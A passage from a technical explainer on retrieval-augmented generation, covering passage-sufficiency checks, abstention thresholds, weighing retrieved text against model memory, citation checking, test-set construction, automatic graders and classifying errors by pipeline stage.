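| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Adding passages also made models less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. Two of the researchers report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions for which the search found too little. Those questions are probably harder, which would account for part of the increase.

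Models are especially likely to answer when they should abstain if the retrieved page contains partial information. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that had the answer removed with pages that gave only its broader category. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions with the first kind of page and 55.3% with the second. In an example about pneumonia, all five models named a particular bacterial type, some with complete confidence.

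These checks can be expensive if a large model runs them. Chen and colleagues built a cheaper one, RINSE, which runs before the model writes anything and takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. It adds up three scores:

- how well the passages cover each part of the question,
- whether any passage contains a piece of text that could be an answer,
- whether a small language model's internal state, after it has read the passages together, resembles its state after reading sufficient ones.

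Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 78.4% when asked directly. RINSE was less impressive when used to decide whether the 12 models should answer. As with the filters for planted documents, a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. RINSE cut the share of insufficient cases that the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also cut the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

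### Answering only the safer questions

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many right answers. On the larger test sets, the strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, which a model can guess, and for others the passages filled a gap in what the model had learned.

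Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. One is the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The other is a yes-or-no verdict on sufficiency from a 24-billion-parameter model. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns from past questions how much weight each signal deserves:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

The system answers only if this probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the weights, invented for this example, are *a* = −2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.5.

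| Case | Confidence | Sufficient | P(correct) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right passage for 2015 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.87 | Answer |
| Only the 2016 passage | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | Abstain |
| Only the 2016 passage, very confident model | 0.98 | 0 | 0.72 | Answer |

The third case may suit a quiz but not a service that promises grounded answers. Such a service should always abstain when the passages are insufficient.

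Researchers judge the method by its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those questions. At the same coverage, adding the sufficiency signal improved accuracy over confidence alone by more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the improvement was more than 5% at about 70% coverage. The signal made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that need several facts, because the statistical model gave it no weight.

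### Searching again or showing disagreement

If the retrieved passages are insufficient, the missing fact may still be in the store. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks whether the passages are sufficient before answering and identifies what is missing. For example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds only the medicines and the diet. The check finds that allergies are missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events", and the second search finds the allergic reactions.

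Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly and was up to 34% more accurate than standard RAG. Google doesn't report how much more time or money the system takes than standard RAG. The gain depends on the answer being in the store.

Some questions have no answer in any store. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to abstain from answering questions that rest on a false premise, contradict themselves or ask for highly uncertain predictions. The prompt also covers ambiguous questions, but for those a system would do better to ask the user what they mean.

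If a second search finds only part of the answer, the system can give that part and say what is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that tests usually score one answer per question, but in this case the model should answer some parts and abstain on others.

When two passages contradict each other, the system can show both with their sources and dates. A reader with a payslip or contract at hand may be able to tell which applies. But many models fail to detect the conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source.

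A model may also report a disagreement where there is none, for example between California's rates for 2015 and 2016. The program can reduce these errors by comparing figures only when the passages cover the same place, date and subject.

### Predicting whether retrieval will help

A system could also skip retrieval when it expects passages to make the answer worse. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the benefit for each question as

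gain = log (quality of the answer with passages ÷ quality of the answer without)

A positive gain means the passages helped. On HotpotQA, the gain was negative for more than 30% of questions. The researchers then tested how well various signals predicted the gain. The table gives the range of correlations across two language models, two search methods, three test sets and three measures of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the signal predicted the gain perfectly, and 0 would mean it was useless as a predictor.

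| Signal | Available | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about the words in the question | Before the search | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Scores and order of the search results | After the search | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Small trained model that reads the question and passages | After the search | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Trained reading of the language model's internal state | Before it writes an answer | 0.35 to 0.61 |
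| Small trained model that also reads both answers | After it has written two answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The first row covers only word statistics, such as how rare the words are, so other methods might still predict better from the question alone. The signal in the last row is the most accurate, but the system has to write two answers to get it.

One model's average score on Natural Questions was 0.380 without retrieval and 0.477 with retrieval for every question. Using the model's internal state to choose when to retrieve raised the score to 0.501, while a perfect choice for each question would have reached 0.558. These results used BM25 search. With embedding search, which found better passages, the gains from choosing were usually smaller.

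Whenever the method skips retrieval, the user receives an answer without a source, a drawback these scores don't measure. The method therefore suits general knowledge questions better than questions about a company's documents.

### Weighing the passages against the model's own knowledge

A builder can also mix the two sources while the model writes. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from the observation that someone who asks what a contract says wants the model to follow the text, even if the text is odd, while someone who asks for a fact wants the truth, even if a passage gets it wrong.

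Their method calculates three sets of probabilities for each next word. One comes from the ordinary prompt with its passages, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet, and one from prompts without any passages. It combines them as

p_final ∝ p_ordinary × (p_passage ÷ p_memory)^λ

A positive λ favours the passages and a negative λ favours the model's memory. When the last two sets agree, λ is close to zero and little changes. When they differ, the sign of λ depends mainly on the user's intent and on which source gives the more definite prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false passage gives California's 2015 wage as $10.00 and the model's memory gives $9.00.

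| Next word | Ordinary | Passage | Memory | Final, λ = 0.5 | Final, λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$10.00" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "$9.00" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Telling the model to be sceptical of the passages was much less effective. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without passages. With a misleading passage and an instruction to put the truth first, it answered 42.0% correctly, and the new method raised this to 77.0%. When the passages were right, the method lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the model and test set. When told to follow the passages strictly, models using the method followed false passages at least as often as they did without it, as the instruction requires.

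These tests favour relying on the model's memory, because in every conflict the passage was wrong and the models knew many of the answers. A company that has just changed its prices has the opposite problem, because the passage is correct and the model's memory is outdated. The method also needs the probability of each word under several prompts, which many hosted services don't provide in full.

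### Training a model to check itself

Self-RAG, a method from 2023, trains the model to make such decisions by writing special markers with its text. The markers trigger a search when the model needs one and grade the passages and the model's own output. Corrective RAG (CRAG), from 2024, uses a separate small model to grade the search results and replace poor ones. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Self-RAG's grades correctly separated sufficient from insufficient passages 74.6% of the time, the best result among ten earlier methods, and CRAG's did so 63.2% of the time.

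More recent methods, such as TruthRL and GRACE, train the model with different rewards for correct answers, invented answers and abstentions. Chen and colleagues object that such training teaches a model which questions it can answer regardless of what the passages contain. A model that has memorized the $9.00 figure for California earns the reward even if its prompt contains only the 2016 passage. They add that later training for other purposes can weaken this behavior.

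Simple training to abstain can make a model abstain less. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient. On MuSiQue, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions after training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training was unstable, though, and results varied widely between its stages.

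### What a citation guarantees

A citation identifies a text but doesn't guarantee that the text supports the sentence it's attached to. A model can attach the wrong passage, and some systems may add citations after the answer is finished.

The news audit described earlier found significant problems with sources in 31% of answers, and the legal audit also found citations that did not support the answer. Neither audit gives a rate of unsupported citations, because both included other faults and counted answers rather than citations. An answer with one bad link out of ten counted the same as an answer with ten bad links.

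A program can check each citation with an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Joren and colleagues tested one on their 115 cases, giving it the reference answers. It accepted only 72.6% of the sufficient sets of passages, though 93.8% of the sets it accepted were sufficient. A citation check built on such a model would probably reject many good citations.

A citation that passes the check guarantees only that the source and the answer agree. If the model answers "$10.00" and cites the false passage about 2015, the citation is accurate but the answer is wrong. Showing each passage's date and place beside the link helps the reader notice when a source covers the wrong time or place.

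### A medical help line and a shopping assistant

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one and *r* the cost of refusing. Answering is better than refusing if

p × b − (1 − p) × h > −r, which means p > (h − r) ÷ (b + h)

If a wrong answer from a shopping assistant does twice as much harm as a right one does good, and refusing does no harm, the assistant should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is right, is above 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If a wrong dose on a medical help line does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50 ÷ 51, or 98%. If callers have nowhere else to turn, so that refusing does 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold falls to 40 ÷ 51, or 78%. A help line should pass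 callers to a nurse when the assistant refuses, so that refusing does less harm and the threshold can stay high.

The formula needs a reliable *p*, but a model can be highly confident in a false passage, so the builder also needs rules for particular situations.

| Situation | Medical help line | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The passages answer the question | Answer from approved guidance, with its date | Answer and link to the product page |
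| The passages cover only part of it | Name the gap and pass the caller on | Give the known part and name the gap |
| The sources disagree | Pass both sources to a nurse | Use the current product record |
| A second search finds nothing | Abstain and pass the caller on | Give general advice, labelled as such |
| The question is urgent | Direct the caller to emergency services before any search | Pass the customer to staff |

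The help line should not fill gaps in its guidance from the model's own knowledge. CLADE's results suggest that if the guidance mentions only "bacterial pneumonia", a model may name a specific type anyway. An abstention rule in the prompt would not be enough, so a separate check should run before the caller sees the answer.

The shopping assistant can use the model's knowledge to explain how wool differs from fleece, but it should take prices, stock and return periods only from current records. It should handle questions about allergens or the safety of a child's car seat by the same rules as the help line, even though customers ask them in a shop.

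## Testing the system and tracing its errors

Rules about when to answer help only if the system follows them. To check that, the builder needs questions whose right responses are already known. Public test sets can't replace these questions, because results vary so much from one collection to another.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the test questions should come from users. *The Embedding Upgrade That Silently Re-Ranks Your Entire Corpus* (2026), a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, recommends using a few hundred of the most common and most critical questions, each paired with the documents the search should return.

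The builder should keep test questions as users typed them, including any background story. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, each opening with a short scenario. For 71.3% of the questions without an answer in the store, the search returned a passage that matched the scenario but not the missing fact. Without the scenarios, all ten models tested correctly declined to answer more often.

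The set also needs questions that the system should decline. Suppose a store holds only state minimum wages, starting in 1968.

| Question | Nearest passages in the store | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 | The right rate and the 2016 rate | $9.00 |
| Berkeley's own minimum wage on 1 January 2015 | California's rate on that date | Abstain |
| California's minimum wage on 1 January 1960 | California's rate in 1968 | Abstain |

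The Berkeley question is the most useful of the three because the search will return a true figure for the wrong place. *LatentAudit* (2026) builds similar cases from 400 well-supported answers, making four versions of each. The evidence supports the answer in the first version, contradicts it in the second, covers a similar topic but comes from the wrong source in the third, and supports only part of the answer in the fourth.

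Testers can create unanswerable questions by writing them from documents newer than those in the store. Thakur and colleagues filled their store with wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and drew 300 unanswerable questions from pages created later. The same program wrote the answerable questions, so that the wording would not reveal which were which, and the researchers dropped any question with a cue such as "new" or "recently". A second model checked that the older pages did not contain the answers, and people reviewed the unanswerable questions and removed 21 malformed ones. A company could do the same by leaving last month's documents out of a test copy of its store and writing questions from them.

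A language model can also write the whole test set. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) generates questions from a store already in use, but warns that results may be biased if the same store and similar search models are used both to write the questions and to test the system. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) adds that a capable system can reproduce facts that a language model chose as the marking criteria. People should therefore write some of the reference answers.

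### Marking the right passages

Someone has to mark every passage that answers each question, because recall@k and nDCG@10 are calculated from these marks. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context also works for this marking. For an ambiguous question, it requires the passages to settle which meaning applies as well as give the answer.

Language models are unreliable at judging search results. In *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini recognised 77% of the searches that had returned everything a question needed, but it also accepted 17% to 19% of the searches that had not. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the best model gave the same grade as trained human assessors for only 34% of passages on a five-point relevance scale. The TREC questions were long and had several parts,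 so a yes-or-no judgement on a short factual question should be easier.

### Running each question three times

The builder runs every question under three conditions:

1. closed-book, without any passages,
2. with the passages that the system retrieves,
3. with the right passage, supplied by hand.

The third run applies only to questions that the store can answer. The combination of results suggests where to look.

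| Closed-book | Retrieved passages | Right passage supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Retrieval worked |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search missed the passage, or another passage misled the model |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The retrieved passages cost the model an answer it knew |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't use the passage, or the reference answer is faulty |
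| Right | Right | Right | The answer alone can't show whether the search worked |

The medical test by Rahat and colleagues, described earlier, followed this design. In it, retrieving one passage raised accuracy by 15.6 points, out of a possible gain of 41.8.

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) uses the first two runs to sort questions into four groups, by whether the model can answer on its own and whether the first three passages contain the answer. It treats abstaining as correct only when neither is true, which is too lenient for a service that promises grounded answers.

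Another test can use a store with nothing relevant in it. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used such a store to measure how certain models are of their answers. More accurate systems were usually more certain, but this correlation did not hold when the retrieved text was irrelevant. A builder who uses a model's confidence to decide when to abstain should therefore test that measure on bad retrieval too.

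### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish a refusal from a false statement. Von Däniken and colleagues gave three models the same retrieved passages for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the results in per cent, and the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
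| Apertus 8B | 23.9 | 2.8 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2 | 25.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3 | 35.5 | 40.2 |

The three models are equally accurate, but Apertus gave almost twice as many wrong answers as Qwen3.5. All three figures for wrong answers are too high in absolute terms, because an answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct.

Thakur and colleagues also distinguish abstaining from claiming that something doesn't exist. They asked how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides, an item that the wiki first documented after their cut-off date. One model replied that the context did not contain the answer. Another replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would therefore provide 0 points. The second reply looks cautious, but it makes a false claim by treating an item missing from the store as missing from the game.

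Counting abstentions can also show whether changes meant to improve the search make models less likely to abstain when they should. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times, average accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%), but the models correctly abstained significantly less often in 30 of 40 combinations of model and setting. Adding query rewriting and reranking also lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested.

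### Faithful answers that are wrong

An answer is faithful if the supplied passages support it, and correct if it is true. For example, an answer about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 could be faithful and correct, faithful but incorrect, correct but unfaithful, or neither.

| | True | Untrue |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support it** | "$9.00", from the right passage | "$10.00", from the false passage about 2015 |
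| **Passages do not support it** | "$9.00", from training, when the search returned only the 2016 passage | "$8.50", although the right passage was in the prompt |

A faithfulness score measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, so an answer that accurately repeats a false passage gets a perfect score. The same can happen with an out-of-scope passage. If the search returns only the 2016 passage and the model answers "The minimum wage is $10.00", the passage supports the answer, which doesn't address the question.

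*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. The precision score for the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852 across the methods, but faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. Faithfulness was highest, at 0.978, when the model received no passages, because there was nothing for the answer to contradict. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers, which may have raised the scores but doesn't explain why they were so similar.

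An answer can also earn a high support score by containing very little. In the TREC test, the entry with the highest support score, 0.84 out of 1, fully covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 entries that people graded by hand. The entry that covered the most essential facts (39%) scored 0.36 for support. A builder should therefore report faithfulness together with correctness and search quality.

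### How far to trust an automatic grader

Grading hundreds of answers by hand after every change is slow, so many teams use a language model instead. Researchers compare the model's grades with human grades, often using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Recent results range from excellent to nearly useless. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) and *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, gave the grader a reference answer and asked whether each answer was right or wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a policy assistant for students, had GPT-5.4 grade answers from 0 to 2.

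| Test | What the grader judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* | Right or wrong | 95.8%, kappa 0.91 |
| Thakur and colleagues | Abstention, denial or attempted answer | 96% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Right or wrong | 88.3% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Accuracy, in three grades | Kappa 0.66 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Support from the passages, 0 to 2 | Kappa 0.40 |
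| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Correctness, 0 to 2 | Kappa 0.14 |

Graders do best with a clear reference answer and a simple decision. The first figure may make the grader look better than it is, because the people who checked it saw its verdict before giving their own. People also disagree with each other. Thakur and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on accuracy at a kappa of only 0.42, lower than their agreement with the grader.

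LLM graders can be too strict or too lenient. The legal grader rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed only 3% of those that people rejected. GPT-5.4 was too lenient, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 where people gave 1.24. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) lists leniency among the known biases of such graders, along with a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order of answers.

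An automatic grader is more useful for comparing systems than for judging single answers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that automatic scores agreed strongly with people's scores for entire systems, but less strongly on individual questions. For citations, Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B ranked the systems much as human assessors did but gave almost all of them higher scores, in one case 0.68 instead of 0.41. The builder can use such a grader to choose between two versions, but should not publish its score as the error rate.

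A sample graded by hand allows a correction. If the grader passes a share *g* of all answers, accepts a share *t* of the right ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (g − f) ÷ (t − f)

In one of von Däniken and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini accepted 52% of Qwen3.5's answers. It accepted 94% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.52 − 0.32) ÷ (0.94 − 0.32) = 32%, compared with 33% when answers were matched to the references. Some of the "wrong" answers it accepted were probably right but worded differently from the reference.

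More automatic grades can't replace the sample of fully marked questions. Adding 5,000 automatic grades to 200 fully marked questions narrowed the uncertainty about accuracy only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

Human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined summaries that human annotators had checked for unsupported statements. Where two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, two reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one test set and 87% on the other. The reviewers were two of the researchers and had read the models' reasons, which may have influenced them. Even so, a disagreement with the grader is a good reason to recheck the reference answer.

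For dates, amounts and names, a program can check the answer against a reference. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) did this for 10,890 answers and got almost the same scores as its language-model grader. The largest gap was between scores of 0.539 and 0.547.

### Sorting errors by stage

A list of wrong answers becomes useful once the builder knows which part of the system caused each one. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025; EACL 2026) divides errors into 16 types across four stages. The paper's system used 128-token windows, retrieved eight passages, kept five after reranking and generated answers with Llama 3 8B. It gave wrong answers to 832 of 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. The table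 shows the main error type that an automatic classifier assigned to each wrong answer.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Overchunking | Passages are too small to make sense alone | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Passages mix several subjects | 32 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a fact from its subject | 207 |
| Search | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the needed passages | 229 |
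| | Low relevance | Passages relate only loosely to the question | 33 |
| | Semantic drift | Passages share keywords but not the intent | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops needed passages | 53 |
| | Low precision | The reranker favours irrelevant passages | 6 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers where it should abstain | 6 |
| | Fabricated content | The model invents details | 34 |
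| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its training instead of the passages | 4 |
| | Incomplete answer | Important details are missing | 17 |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misreads the passages | 178 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but beside the point | 14 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | Dates or events are in the wrong order | 3 |
| | Numerical error | Figures or calculations are wrong | 16 |

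Splitting the documents caused 28.7% of the errors, search 31.5%, reranking 7.1% and generation 32.7%. Invented content, which gets most of the public attention, accounted for only 4%. In one example of context mismatch, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer calls it "the country", so the search ranks that passage too low.

The classifier works backwards to find the stage that caused the error. If more than half of the passages needed for the answer reached the model, or if no such passage exists, it attributes the error to generation. Otherwise, it attributes the error to reranking if the reranker removed a needed passage. If not, a language model lists the concepts in the question, and the classifier attributes the error to splitting if the needed passages contain fewer than 80% of those concepts. The remaining errors count as search errors.

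To check the classifier, the researchers labelled 406 of the answers themselves and confirmed 377 as wrong. The classifier's labels matched theirs for the stage of the error in 57.8% of these and for the type in 40.3%. The researchers attributed 43% of the errors to search and 25% to generation, while the classifier attributed 34% to search and 32% to generation. One reason for the difference may be that the researchers looked for the earliest stage at which something went wrong, whereas the classifier starts from the last. The counts in the table therefore probably understate the problems with search.

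The counts were still good enough to guide repairs. After Leung and colleagues switched to splitting at sentence ends, and retrieved and kept more passages, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Splitting errors dropped from 239 to 88 and search errors from 262 to 130, while generation errors rose from 272 to 288. The mix of errors also depends on the documents. A second test set with hand-prepared passages produced no splitting errors.

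The scheme has no category for passages that are outdated, false or planted by an attacker. A builder should add one, plus a label for true passages about the wrong date, place or person. Otherwise these cases will end up under "low relevance" or "misinterpretation", and nobody will correct the store.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a builder tests a system on 200 questions that the store can answer and records whether the search returned the right passage.

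| Right passage | Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 150 | 135 | 10 | 5 |
| Not retrieved | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 25 | 25 |

The system answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy is 90% when the search returns the right passage and 30% when it doesn't. Of the 25 wrong answers, 20 (80%) came after a failed search. Even a perfect prompt could correct only the 5 wrong answers and 10 needless abstentions in the first row, which would raise accuracy to 82.5%. If better search brought accuracy on the other 50 questions up to that of the first 150, overall accuracy would be 90%.

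A stricter instruction to abstain might turn some of the 20 wrong answers into abstentions, but it can't make them right. It might also make the model abstain on some of the 15 questions in the same row that it now answers correctly.

To confirm the cause, the builder supplies the right passage by hand for each of the 20 questions. If an answer is still wrong, the model is also a cause of the error. For the other questions, the builder checks whether the first search missed the passage or the reranker dropped it, because the two faults need different fixes. Reading the passage will show whether its date or subject was lost when the document was split.

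With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the 75% is about 6 points either way. The 80% is based on only 25 wrong answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. These estimates are precise enough to justify starting with the search, but not to compare two search methods that differ by a few points.

If there is time to mark more questions, von Däniken and colleagues' results help decide what to mark. Having people grade more answers is the better way to estimate accuracy. Checking whether the search succeeded is more efficient for estimating how often the model behaves properly, meaning that it abstains after a failed search and answers correctly after a successful one. Because a program can detect abstentions, checking the search is enough to judge every case except those in which the model received the right passage and answered.

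### After release

The builder should watch the documents first, because a new one can make a reference answer outdated or answer a question that the test set lists as unanswerable. It also adds passages that can take the place of relevant ones in the prompt, which reduced recall in the Wyoming transport chatbot. After every large import, the builder should therefore review the reference answers and marked passages that the new documents affect, then rerun the test set.

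Users' questions also change. A new product or law brings words and subjects that the original test set doesn't cover. Every month, the builder can draw a random sample of recent questions, grade the answers by hand and add some of the questions to the set. A sudden rise in abstentions may point to a subject missing from the store. A fall may mean that the search has improved, or that it has begun to return passages that only look like answers. To let the builder trace the cause of either change, the system has to save each question with its rewritten form, the passages and their scores, the answer, and the versions of the models and the store.

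Changing the embedding model is the largest job, because all the documents need new embeddings. *Embedding Model Churn* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that this applies even to a newer version from the same supplier. *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, notes that the old embeddings stay in place until the operator overwrites or removes them, so an unfinished change can leave old and new embeddings mixed without any visible error, as described earlier.

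A safer way is to build a second store with the new model and run the test questions on both. If the new model does better, the operator switches both questions and documents to it at the same time and keeps the old store until the new one has proved reliable. The operator also needs to reset any minimum score for retrieved passages, because two models rarely score on the same scale.

An adapter can postpone re-embedding when doing it all at once is too expensive. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla trains a small component on a sample of texts embedded by both the old and new models. It converts each new question's embedding into the old model's form, so the existing index still works. In tests on text collections and a million images, this recovered 95–99% of the retrieval recall. The lost recall could be concentrated in questions about exact dates and amounts, so the builder should score those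 separately before relying on an adapter.
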